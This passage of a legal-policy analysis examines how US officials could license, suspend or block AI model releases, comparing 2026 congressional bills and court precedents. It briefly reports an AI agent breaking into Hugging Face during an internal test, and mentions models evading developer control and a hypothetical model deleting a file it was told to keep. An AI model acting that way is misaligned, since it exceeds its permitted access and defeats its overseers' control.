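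One export order against a model is too little evidence to predict how often officials will issue another, though they may not need to issue many. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were increasingly replacing public rules. Kessler said he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". The bureau had already used letters to change its policy on chips in 2025, so the practice was established before anyone applied it to a model.

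### Removing the power to block as well as the licence

If a legislature refuses to enact a licensing requirement, officials keep every other power they can stretch to cover AI. They may also be more likely to stretch one, because they will have no better tool when they believe a model is dangerous. Drafters who want no licence, or a strictly limited one, therefore have to restrict those other powers expressly.

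The words of section 3(c) would not do this even if Congress enacted them. A clause that says "nothing in this Act authorizes" a licence only tells courts how to read that Act. A clause that says "no officer may" require official consent before a release limits officials whatever law they rely on. For a regime that has its own emergency procedure, the clause might read:

1. No federal officer may use export, emergency, procurement or defence-production powers to stop or delay the release of a model in the United States, except as this Act allows.
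2. The Commerce Department may still control transfers of model weights abroad, and access by foreign governments, companies and people that it names.
3. If a developer can obey an export order only by withdrawing a model from users in the United States, the order counts as an emergency suspension under this Act. It ends after 14 days unless a hearing has begun.
4. An official who asks a developer to delay or limit a release must make the request in writing and give reasons. The department publishes the request within 30 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
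5. No official may use a developer's refusal of such a request as a ground for action under any other law.

Item 2 is necessary because some AI exports are dangerous. If a company sent a powerful model's weights to a hostile intelligence service, nobody could get them back. The department could still tell Anthropic to cut off a particular Chinese company, which Anthropic could do without closing Fable to everyone else.

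Under item 3, the June 12 letter would have expired on June 26 unless the government had begun a hearing. Officials would have had to show Anthropic their evidence within those two weeks. If Sacks was right about the danger, they should have been able to do that, and a secure hearing could have protected the technical details. Because the item depends on what a developer can technically do, a company might exaggerate how hard it is to separate foreign users from American ones. The hearing could also test that claim.

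Items 4 and 5, which deal with the treatment of GPT-5.6, would be harder to enforce. An official can phone instead of writing, and a company that hopes for a government contract will not report the call. Officials can also usually find another reason to act against a developer that refused them. Publication would still help customers and competitors, who could see that a release was late because the government had asked for a delay.

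Congress could also adopt only items 1 and 2, without an emergency procedure. That would protect developers from another letter like the one to Anthropic, but it would leave the government with no fast way to stop a release that really was catastrophic. Anthropic had just lost the use of its best models, but it still wrote on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

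## Giving courts and independent officials a check on refusals

A developer can rely on a closed list of grounds, or on a 14-day limit on suspensions, only if somebody other than the licensing official enforces it. If the authority refuses Alder a licence for Heron and Alder sues, its chances of winning depend a good deal on whether Congress created the licence or officials improvised one from an older power. The ratings below are rough judgments from past cases, because no US court has yet ruled on a refusal to let a company release an AI model.

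| Alder's argument | Against a licence that Congress enacted | Against an older power stretched to cover AI |
|---|---|---|
| Congress gave away too much of its power | Very weak | Very weak |
| The statute does not authorise the refusal | Weak, unless officials went outside its grounds | Fairly strong, but much weaker under export law |
| The refusal was arbitrary | Moderate | Moderate, but normally unavailable under export law |
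| Alder had no fair hearing | Moderate, if the statute entitles qualified applicants to a licence | Uncertain |
| The licence restrains expression | Weak against a narrow weapons test, strong against a vague standard | Uncertain |

### Delegation, deference and major questions

Courts still apply the weak "intelligible principle" test to claims that Congress has given an agency too much power. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, schools and poor households, even though the statute sets no maximum on what phone companies pay into it. The Court reasoned that Congress had made clear both the general policy and the limits of the agency's power. It found enough of a limit in the statute's word "sufficient", which bars the agency from collecting more than the subsidies need. A *Harvard Law Review* comment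 on the case notes that the Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935.

According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, the Court probably left this test alone because it had already restrained agencies by ending judges' deference to them on the meaning of statutes and by developing the major-questions doctrine.

*Loper Bright* (2024) ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of statutes. This would help Alder if it disagreed with officials about a word, such as whether sharing Heron with a hundred business partners is a "release". It would help much less if they disagreed about whether Heron helps an amateur to grow a virus. In a 1983 case on nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. *Loper Bright* also accepts that Congress may leave a choice to an agency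 by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", so a drafter who uses those words would undo much of what developers gained from the decision.

Alder's best ordinary argument would probably be that the refusal was arbitrary, for example because officials ignored a test result or didn't explain why they had approved a similar model. But a court that agrees will normally send the case back to the agency, which may refuse again with better reasons. By then Heron would have lost its lead. The statute should let the court set a deadline for the new decision and bar the agency from refusing on grounds it could have raised the first time.

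The Constitution guarantees a fair procedure only to people who stand to lose something they are entitled to. A new applicant usually has no entitlement to a licence that officials "may" grant, but a qualified applicant has a much better claim if officials "shall" grant it to anyone who meets listed conditions. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider a challenge on these grounds a small risk for the government, but advise regulators to state what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

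Under the major-questions doctrine, courts require clear words from Congress before finding that a statute grants a power of great economic and political importance. This helps a company when officials rely on an old or vague law. The leading recent case is the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president impose tariffs. The Act lets him "regulate" imports but does not mention tariffs, and no president had used it to impose any in about half a century. Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices relied on the doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergency laws. Three more justices thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, and three dissented.

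A developer could make similar arguments against a letter like the one Anthropic received. Export law does not mention taking a model away from American users, and no official had used it that way before. But Roberts relied heavily on the Constitution's grant of the tariff power to Congress alone, and he left the president more room in other foreign matters. The dissenters wanted an exception for foreign affairs. So the doctrine would help Alder more against a domestic licence based on an old safety law than against an export order.

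Mark and Scher work for organisations concerned with catastrophic risks from AI and consider approval rules sound policy, but they conclude that under the doctrine an agency will need a new statute to impose them. If Congress passed one, the argument would mostly no longer apply.

### Licences for films and newspaper boxes

A prior restraint is a government bar on expression before it takes place, and American courts distrust it more than punishment afterwards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema owner showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors, who would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the censorship law lacked three safeguards:

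- the censor, not the exhibitor, must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected;
- any restraint before the court rules must be short and only preserve the existing situation;
- the court must decide promptly.

In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), a newspaper challenged a permit law without first applying for a permit. The law let the mayor decide which newspapers could put sales boxes on public pavements, and add any conditions he considered necessary and reasonable. The Court ruled for the newspaper by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that a publisher that needs the mayor's goodwill every year may soften its criticism of him, and that no court could detect this by reviewing individual refusals. Alder could use the same reasoning to challenge a "public interest" test without waiting for a refusal.

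But the Court limited this kind of challenge to laws closely connected with expression, and gave building permit laws as an example of those that are not. In 2002 it also held that Chicago's park permits did not need the *Freedman* safeguards, because the city did not judge what people would say in the parks. Alder would have to show that releasing a model is more like distributing a newspaper than putting up a building, and the closest precedent involves software.

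### Bernstein and the encryption licence

Around 1990 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, invented an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them. Officials classed Snuffle as a munition, and in 1993 they classed the paper as one too. They reversed their decision on the paper only after he sued in 1995.

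A federal judge in San Francisco ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. President Clinton then moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department, whose rules the judge also struck down. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her in May 1999 by two votes to one. The majority thought cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, while the dissenting judge saw it mainly as a tool for encrypting messages. Under the department's rules, officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security and foreign policy, internal appeals had no firm deadline, and applicants could not go to court.

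In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, before any rehearing, and the case went back to the trial court. In 2003 the judge dismissed it because the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work. The 1999 opinion is therefore not binding precedent anywhere.

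Under the rules of 2000, people no longer needed a licence to publish encryption source code on the internet. They only had to send the government a copy or the web address, and they did not have to wait for an answer. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped this notice for programs that use standard methods, which covered most published encryption code.

It is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed. Software companies had lobbied against the controls for years, foreign competitors already sold strong encryption, and online shopping depended on it. The White House announced the change two weeks before the court withdrew its opinion. The prospect of losing again probably helped, but a developer can't count on a court case alone to have the same result.

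### Are model weights like source code?

In 2000 the appeals court in Cincinnati held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers encryption source code. In 2001 the appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It treated the code as speech but applied a more lenient test than it would to a ban on ideas, because the order restricted what the program did.

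Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model, but not its weights. Nobody can read billions of numbers and learn an idea from them as a cryptographer could from Snuffle. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and write that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code, but the 1999 majority left that question open. A developer could reply that researchers publish weights so that others can check and extend their findings, and that the New York court did not require code to be easy to read.

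The First Amendment might also apply to a model because of the answers it gives. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people use a model to write, but not to give the model its own rights. In a 2025 lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

The outcome may depend more on why officials refuse than on whether model weights count as expression. If they refuse because Heron gives working help with a virus, their reason concerns what the model enables people to do. A court could probably uphold that refusal even if it treated the model as expression, just as the Supreme Court in 2025 upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. A refusal because Heron writes satire would almost certainly be unlawful, but Alder would find it hard to prove that this was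 the reason, so written grounds matter here too.

A licence to publish research would be far harder to defend. Mark and Scher think a scheme to classify AI research would have to meet the strictest test, under which the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. It has persuaded a judge of something like this at least once, in March 1979, when a federal court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published similar information.

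If officials only ask a developer to hold back a model, as happened with GPT-5.6, there may be no decision to challenge in court. The company could still sue, but it would have to prove that the request was really a threat. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue such a claim against a New York official accused of pressing insurers to stop doing business with the group. Few companies will want to sue an agency they depend on.

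### Export decisions and secret evidence

The usual checks on agencies barely apply to export controls. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), section 4821 of title 50, exempts functions under the Export Control Reform Act from the ordinary rules on public comment and judicial review. The exceptions are narrow and mainly concern penalties, so the exemption covers refusing a licence, adding an item to the control list, sending an is-informed letter and putting a company on the Entity List. It also weakens the developer's position in disputes over what the law means, because *Loper Bright* is based on the same judicial review provisions.

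An exporter can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside their powers. The second argument is very hard to win, because the company must usually show that officials broke a clear command in the statute, not just that its own reading is better. In 2022, a spinning mill in Xinjiang challenged its place on the Entity List, where the Commerce Department had put it for using forced labour. The mill denied the allegation, but the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing (Justia, *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, 2022). Anthropic would have faced the same obstacle if it had argued that remote use is not an export.

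Courts scrutinize security decisions under other laws more closely. In *SZ DJI Technology Co. v. United States Department of Defense*, the drone maker DJI challenged its place on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. It could argue that the Pentagon lacked evidence and had explained its decision badly, as well as that the procedure was unfair. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled partly for each side and sent the case back. Both lawsuits involved national security, so the subject alone does not explain why a court can examine the evidence in one and hardly at all in the other.

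Critics have objected to the export exemption for decades. According to the National Academies, the Export Administration Act of 1979 was the only major export-control statute to shield the Commerce Department in this way. ACUS's *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991) urged Congress to repeal the exemption, though ACUS also wanted courts to avoid burdening foreign policy. Congress put the exemption back into law in 2018. Moloney (2025) values the expertise behind the Entity List but finds that listings often lack transparency and involve long delays. If an AI statute uses export powers, it should at least restore ordinary review for orders that restrict Americans' use of a model.

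Secrecy limits a challenge even where the law allows one. The government can show classified evidence to the judge alone, and Alder cannot rebut a test it has never seen. Courts sometimes require partial disclosure. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell wind farms near a navy site in Oregon, was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. In Britain, security-cleared lawyers called special advocates can challenge secret evidence on a person's behalf, but after seeing it they can seldom discuss the case with that person.

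An AI statute could require an unclassified summary detailed enough for the developer to answer, and let the developer's cleared lawyers and engineers see the classified material. This would work better here than in most security cases because frontier developers already employ people with clearances, though it would help a small newcomer less.

### Who should decide

In January 2024, Smith suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new commission as the licensing authority. Congress could still hope to keep a president from firing commissioners for their decisions. A president could then remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

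The Supreme Court ended that protection on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, because keeping her was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court held, six to three, that he could fire her, and it overruled what was left of a 1935 precedent. The majority reasoned that officials who exercise the president's power must answer to him so that he can answer to the voters. This argument has some merit, since commissioners nobody can remove may also serve an industry for years without consequence.

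The ruling decided only the FTC's case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) expects it to reach most commissions that make binding rules, judge cases or sue companies. A body that refused AI licences would almost certainly be among them. On the same day, the Court kept the protection for Federal Reserve governors, by a vote of 5–4 according to Ballotpedia. It did so because of the bank's distinct history, which a new AI commission would not share.

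| Who decides | Can the president remove them at will? | Main risk of capture | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A department head | Yes | The White House, and companies with access to it | Emergency orders |
| A commission | Almost certainly | Companies that supply its experts and their next jobs | Publishing tests and deciding ordinary applications |
| Private evaluators | No | Developers that choose and pay them | Running tests |
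| A federal judge | No | Low, but judges depend on the parties' experts | Confirming or ending an order |

A commission still has some advantages. Several people must vote, and those who disagree can publish their reasons. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a quorum or a supermajority. If a commission had five members, at most three from one party, and needed four votes to refuse a licence, the president's party could not refuse one alone. But two members could then block a refusal and let a dangerous model through, so it would be safer to let three members hold a model for 30 days and require four to refuse the licence.

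The president could defeat this by firing the two members from the other party and leaving their seats empty. If the commission needs four members to act, it could not decide anything. Every model would then go on sale unexamined if the default is approval, or be kept off the market if the default is to wait for a decision. The statute should name a stand-in for an empty seat, such as a senior career scientist chosen in advance, though after *Slaughter* the president may be able to remove that person too.

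Private evaluators can do much of the technical work if the agency makes the final decision. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of their industry. Four years later it upheld a law that let producers only make proposals, which an agency could reject, and in *Consumers' Research* the Court followed the later case. So a private laboratory may report that Heron failed a test, but officials must decide whether to refuse it. To keep evaluators honest, the authority could assign them by lot and pay them from a fee charged to every developer.

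Judges are the best protected of the four because they serve for life and Alder will rarely appear before the same one again. They have no staff to test a model, but they can appoint an expert who works for neither side. Judges should not decide ordinary applications, which need published criteria and specialist staff more than independence.

### Acting first and asking a judge soon afterwards

Strong review can delay an urgent order, and American safety law handles this in two ways. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order the miners out at once, and the company can contest the order later. In most other workplaces, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must ask a federal judge to shut the site. Anthropic's draft bill follows the second approach.

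Which is better for AI depends on what each day of waiting costs. Assume there is a 30 percent chance that Heron is as dangerous as officials fear. If it is, there is a 0.1 percent chance each day that somebody causes a disaster with it, at a cost of H. Suspending a safe Heron costs $20 million a day. Acting before the judge rules is worth it if

0.30 × 0.001 × H > 0.70 × $20 million

which means that H must exceed about $47 billion. The figures are invented, but they suggest that an official should act first when a catastrophe is plausible and ask a judge first when the likely harm is ordinary fraud or hacking. If Alder is about to publish Heron's weights, the case for acting first is much stronger, because nobody can undo the release.

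Congress has previously let officials act quickly and face review afterward. In an emergency, the attorney general can start wiretapping a suspected foreign agent but must apply to a special court within seven days. An earlier export law, reprinted in the U.S. Code (2000), let the Commerce Department suspend a company's exports by a temporary order. If the company appealed, an administrative judge had 10 working days to make a recommendation and the secretary had five more to decide. The process was fast, but the secretary made the final decision on his own department's order, and courts had little power to review it.

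The Supreme Court has also accepted specific time limits for restraints on expression. In 1971 it allowed customs officers to seize imported material they thought obscene, provided that the government went to court within 14 days and the case ended within another 60. The 14-day suspension proposed earlier could fit into a somewhat quicker process:

1. The head of the authority may suspend a model at once by a signed order that names the danger and attaches the evidence.
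2. The authority files the order in a federal court within three days. It gives the developer a summary of any secret evidence and shows the rest to the developer's cleared lawyers and engineers.
3. The suspension ends after 14 days unless a hearing has begun, and after 28 days unless a judge has confirmed it.
4. To confirm it, the judge must find substantial evidence of the danger and no narrower order that would contain it.
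5. A confirmed suspension lasts at most 90 days, while the authority decides under the ordinary procedure whether to revoke the licence.
6. If the judge rejects the order, the authority may not suspend the model again on the same evidence.

At $20 million a day, a mistaken order could still cost Alder $560 million before it expired. A private company that asks a federal court for an interim order normally has to post security in case the order turns out to be wrong, but the government does not. Congress could compensate developers when a judge rejects an order, but an official who knows the treasury might owe half a billion dollars may hesitate when the danger is real. Limiting compensation to orders issued without any substantial evidence would therefore be safer.

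Judges may also confirm nearly every refusal. The special court for wiretaps has approved more than 99 percent of the applications it has decided, though the government sometimes changes or withdraws a weak one first. But that court usually hears only from the government, while Alder would appear with its own experts and have a strong reason to point out weaknesses in the evidence.

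## Testing the 2026 bills in Congress

The proposals now before Congress contain some of the protections described so far, such as short suspensions and a role for a judge, but leave out others. Five of the proposals would let the federal government stop or delay an AI model.

- The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would make developers register and undergo audits. The commerce secretary could suspend a dangerous model.
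- The American AI Security Act, from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) time to examine a model before its release.
- The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would make companies keep the ability to shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after an incident.
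- Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to suspend a model. Anthropic would be regulated by its own draft.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced development until the department was ready.

Senate negotiators were also working on a draft in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

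### The checklist

1. **Instrument.** Can a developer go ahead if no official responds?
2. **Coverage.** Can officials extend the law to more developers without the legislature?
3. **Grounds.** Does the text list the dangers that justify stopping a model?
4. **Burden of proof.** Who loses if the evidence is unclear?
5. **Deadline and default.** How long may officials take, and what happens if they are late?
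6. **Conditions.** Must each condition address a listed danger?
7. **Review.** How soon can somebody outside the department examine the decision?
8. **Expiry.** Do orders end by themselves, and does the power?
9. **Other federal powers.** Can officials get the same result under another law?

The answers have to be read together. Broad grounds for an order do less damage if the order ends within two weeks, and the lack of an appeal hardly matters if officials can only ask for names and addresses.

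The FRONTIER and Kill Switch columns below are based on the texts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), as their sponsors published them in July. The other columns are based on press accounts: MeriTalk on the American AI Security Act, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, on the proposed ban. A dash marks a point these accounts do not cover.

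| | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Registration, audits, emergency orders | Review before release, in effect a licence | Duty to keep an off switch; emergency orders | Independent evaluation; court orders | Pause, then safety rules; ban on superintelligence |
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations; more duties for larger companies | "Covered foundation models", under Commerce Department rules | Over $100 million of computing and at least $500 million of revenue | Frontier models | At least 10^25 operations |
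| Who can change coverage | Officials, upward only | – | Officials, every year | – | The new secretary, every year |
| Grounds | Listed risks of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Serious cyber threats; chemical, biological or radiological weapons | An incident that has already happened | Imminent risk of the same size, from three causes | During the pause, being covered is enough |
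| Burden of proof | On the secretary | – | Not stated | On the department, before a judge | – |
| Deadline | Orders last up to 45 days, then 90 at a time | 30 days, plus one extension of 30 | 5 days to answer a petition | – | Pause lasts until the department is ready |
| If officials do nothing | The order lapses | The developer may release | The petition fails and the order stands | The model stays on sale | The pause continues |
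| Conditions | No closed list, but the order must say what would end it | NSA recommendations | Any "proportionate" action | – | The department's safety rules |
| Review | Hearing in the department; court only after a final order | – | Appeals court at once | A judge decides first | – |
| Expiry of the power | None | – | None | – | – |
| Other federal powers | Barred on the same ground | – | Unchanged | Barred | – |

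### Who is covered

The FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning toward its compute threshold, so it would cover Alder's Heron. Its registration and annual audits apply only to a "large" developer, one that, with its affiliates, has had more than $50 million of revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of spending, must also hire a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, argues in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that this covers only a "handful of companies" and spares startups. A rich laboratory with no sales, such as Safe Superintelligence, would avoid registration however much it spent, but the secretary could suspend its model if it was above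 the compute threshold.

Officials may raise the FRONTIER thresholds but never lower them. This protects small developers, but the same clause requires officials to set thresholds that cover the models and developers posing a catastrophic risk. If better methods allowed a model below 10^26 operations to help someone make a biological weapon, officials couldn't comply. Letting them move the thresholds in either direction, within fixed limits, would solve this. The clause also refers to "subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 has only numbered paragraphs. A court would probably work out what Congress meant, but the sponsors should correct the error.

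The Kill Switch Act gives officials far more control over coverage. The homeland security secretary must redefine "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days and every year thereafter, considering several listed factors and any others the secretary "determines relevant". The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use, but the secretary could extend it to almost any AI company.

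The bill's starting definition may also miss the newest models. It covers a company that earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the definition would not cover a company for a model released in March until the following January, because the model had no earnings the year before. By then, several newer models would usually have overtaken it. Counting the company's revenue from all its AI products would close this gap.

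### What officials need before they can act

The FRONTIER Act allows an emergency order only if a model creates a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to harm above the stated size in a single incident. The risk must come from the model giving weapons help that is not publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An official could not use these grounds to act against a model for writing satire.

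The harm must also be "imminent", but the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A risk can be present for years before anyone is hurt, so nearly every catastrophic risk would qualify. If the sponsors want to limit emergency orders to urgent cases, they should require evidence that the harm could happen before the ordinary process ends.

Anthropic's draft uses the same casualty and damage figures, but the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. A company spokesperson told Bloomberg that the draft lets the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports.

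Having a judge decide first reduces the risk of political interference but takes longer. The delay may be short if the department has its evidence ready, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, which would have prevented the June 2026 order against Anthropic. Anthropic's interest doesn't make the clause wrong, since other developers would get the same protection, but Congress should take into account that Anthropic wrote it.

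The Kill Switch Act requires an incident, so officials could not act until something went wrong outside testing, even if a model had shown in tests that it could help make a biological weapon. But the definition of an incident is very broad. It includes ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage from conduct the developer or operator did not intend, and also a "loss-of-control scenario", which need not hurt anyone. Suppose Heron is told to update a hospital's records and deletes a duplicate file that it was told to keep. An official could argue that this was a loss-of-control scenario because Heron was pursuing an unintended goal in a high-stakes setting.

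The bill might not cover the incident that preceded it. In July 2026 an AI agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, while the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties. The sponsors could fix this by excluding a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

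The main argument for the bill, from a supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, is that no law guarantees companies can shut down a system that has escaped human control. That is a good reason to require an off switch, but a requirement to build one need not give officials broad authority over when to use it. The main concern in TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) is that a shutdown would disrupt businesses that rely on the model. The bill partly accounts for this by telling officials to consider slower or partial measures and backup systems.

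### How long officials can keep a model off the market

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a "preliminary determination". The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the secretary can skip both if the danger is too urgent. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary must show "adequate evidence" and let the developer see all the information behind the order. The hearing is not an independent check, because the hearing officer may work for the secretary.

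A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding. The secretary must also lift an order when the danger has passed. These protections are useful, but courts can review a provisional order only if a final order follows or the challenge is constitutional. A secretary could therefore suspend Heron for 45 days and let the order lapse without having to defend it in court against any other challenge. A leading model stays ahead for a median of about 49 days, so the suspension could use up nearly all of Heron's lead.

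The bill stops the secretary from issuing another provisional order on the same facts, but one order is enough to do this damage. The sponsors should let a court review a provisional order after 14 days even if no final order follows.

The Kill Switch Act lets developers go to court sooner. A developer has 60 days to file directly with the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. It can also petition the secretary within 48 hours, but the petition fails if the secretary does not answer within five days. But an order has no end date, and the bill sets no timetable for the court. The developer would have to obey in the meantime or risk a fine of up to $20 million a day. Fines for other violations can reach $2 million a day. If being off the market costs Alder $20 million a day, as assumed earlier, the maximum fine does little more than cancel what Alder would gain by disobeying. The FRONTIER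 Act's maximum fine is $10 million a day, but wilful violations can also lead to ten years in prison.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would start with a pause. The Standard reports that companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until the new department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it early by hiring quickly and issuing weak rules. As described, the pause would also stop a developer from retraining a model to repair a safety fault. The sponsors could allow repairs that do not increase the model's abilities.

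After the pause, officials would have to judge whether a system surpassed human abilities "across most fields" or could destroy or disempower humanity. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could face 20 years in prison, so the definition of such a system needs to be much more precise. Supporters argue that safeguards must be in place before AI becomes too advanced for people to manage, and critics fear that the United States would fall behind competitors.

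### Heron under two bills

The American AI Security Act and the FRONTIER Act differ most in what happens before a release. Suppose both bills' rules are in force and Alder, a very large developer, has its model Heron ready for release on day 0. In the first case, careful testing shows on day 20 that Heron gives amateurs effective help with a dangerous virus. Alder needs 15 days to fix the model once officials act.

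| Day | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alder gives the NSA access and waits | Alder publishes its own risk assessment and releases Heron |
| 20 | The NSA finds the danger | Alder's private evaluator finds the danger |
| 23 | The NSA continues its review | The evaluator reports it, and the secretary suspends Heron |
| 30 | The NSA recommends a repair, which Alder must make | Heron is still off the market |
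| 38 | Alder is still working on the repair | Alder finishes the repair and asks the secretary to lift the order |
| 45 | Alder finishes the repair and releases Heron | Heron is still off the market |
| 52 | Heron is on sale | Last day for the secretary to decide |

Under the American AI Security Act, nobody outside the review gets the dangerous version, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the public can use it for 23 days. At the 0.1 percent daily chance of disaster assumed earlier, the risk over those 23 days is about 2.3 percent. If Alder had published Heron's weights on day 0, the order on day 23 would come too late to recall the copies.

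The secretary could suspend Heron before release, since an emergency order can cover a model still in development. But the FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone outside Alder to test Heron before release. A private evaluator must report at least every six months and chooses when to report more often. The bill therefore gives officials too little chance to stop a clear danger before it reaches the public.

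The NSA's advantage depends on examining models in time. MeriTalk reports that a developer may release its model if the government misses the deadline. If the NSA had not examined Heron by day 60, the dangerous version could go on sale. The drug law of 1938 had the same weakness. The remedy suggested earlier would work here too. After a missed deadline, the developer would have to keep waiting if it plans to publish the weights or if early tests show a weapons risk.

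In the second case, researchers get an ambiguous result on day 20. They gave 40 amateurs a harmless task that resembles part of the work of growing a virus. Four of the 20 who used Heron succeeded, compared with two of the 20 who used an internet search. If Heron made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about one time in three.

| Day | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act |
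|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alder waits | Alder releases Heron |
| 23 | The review continues | The evaluator refers the result to the secretary |
| 30 | The NSA extends its review | After hearing from Alder, the secretary issues a provisional order, and Alder requests a full hearing |
| 60 | The NSA recommends selling Heron only to approved customers | Last day for the secretary to decide after the hearing |
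| 67 | Heron is still restricted | The order has lapsed, unless the secretary missed the deadline or issued a final order |
| 75 | Heron is still restricted | The order has lapsed even if the secretary never decided |

The American AI Security Act gives officials too much discretion in this case. MeriTalk reports that release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but it mentions no standard of proof for making them and no date when they end. The NSA could restrict Heron on evidence that chance could easily explain. Under the FRONTIER Act, Alder would lose 37 days of sales, or about $740 million at $20 million a day, if the secretary took the full 30 days to decide. But the secretary would have to produce adequate evidence or let Heron return.

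The evaluator would have a reason to refer such a weak result even if it did not have to. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator can lose its licence if a model it approved proves too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. It is also immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so an unnecessary warning carries little risk for it. The Commerce Department could correct for this by also checking how often each evaluator's warnings are unfounded.

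Gottheimer says his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. He also argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. This argument is strong where the tests involve secret knowledge of weapons. Cato's warning about political interference applies to his bill too.

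Each bill could borrow from the other. The FRONTIER Act could require an outside test before release when a model is stronger in a listed dangerous ability than the models on sale, or when a developer plans to publish the model's weights. The American AI Security Act could make a recommendation binding only if the NSA shows that the recommendation addresses a listed danger, and could let the developer challenge it in court.

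### Other federal powers and state laws

The FRONTIER Act would largely prevent officials from using another law to impose the same suspension. Its emergency procedure would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an action that ignored this procedure, even though export decisions are normally exempt from ordinary judicial review.

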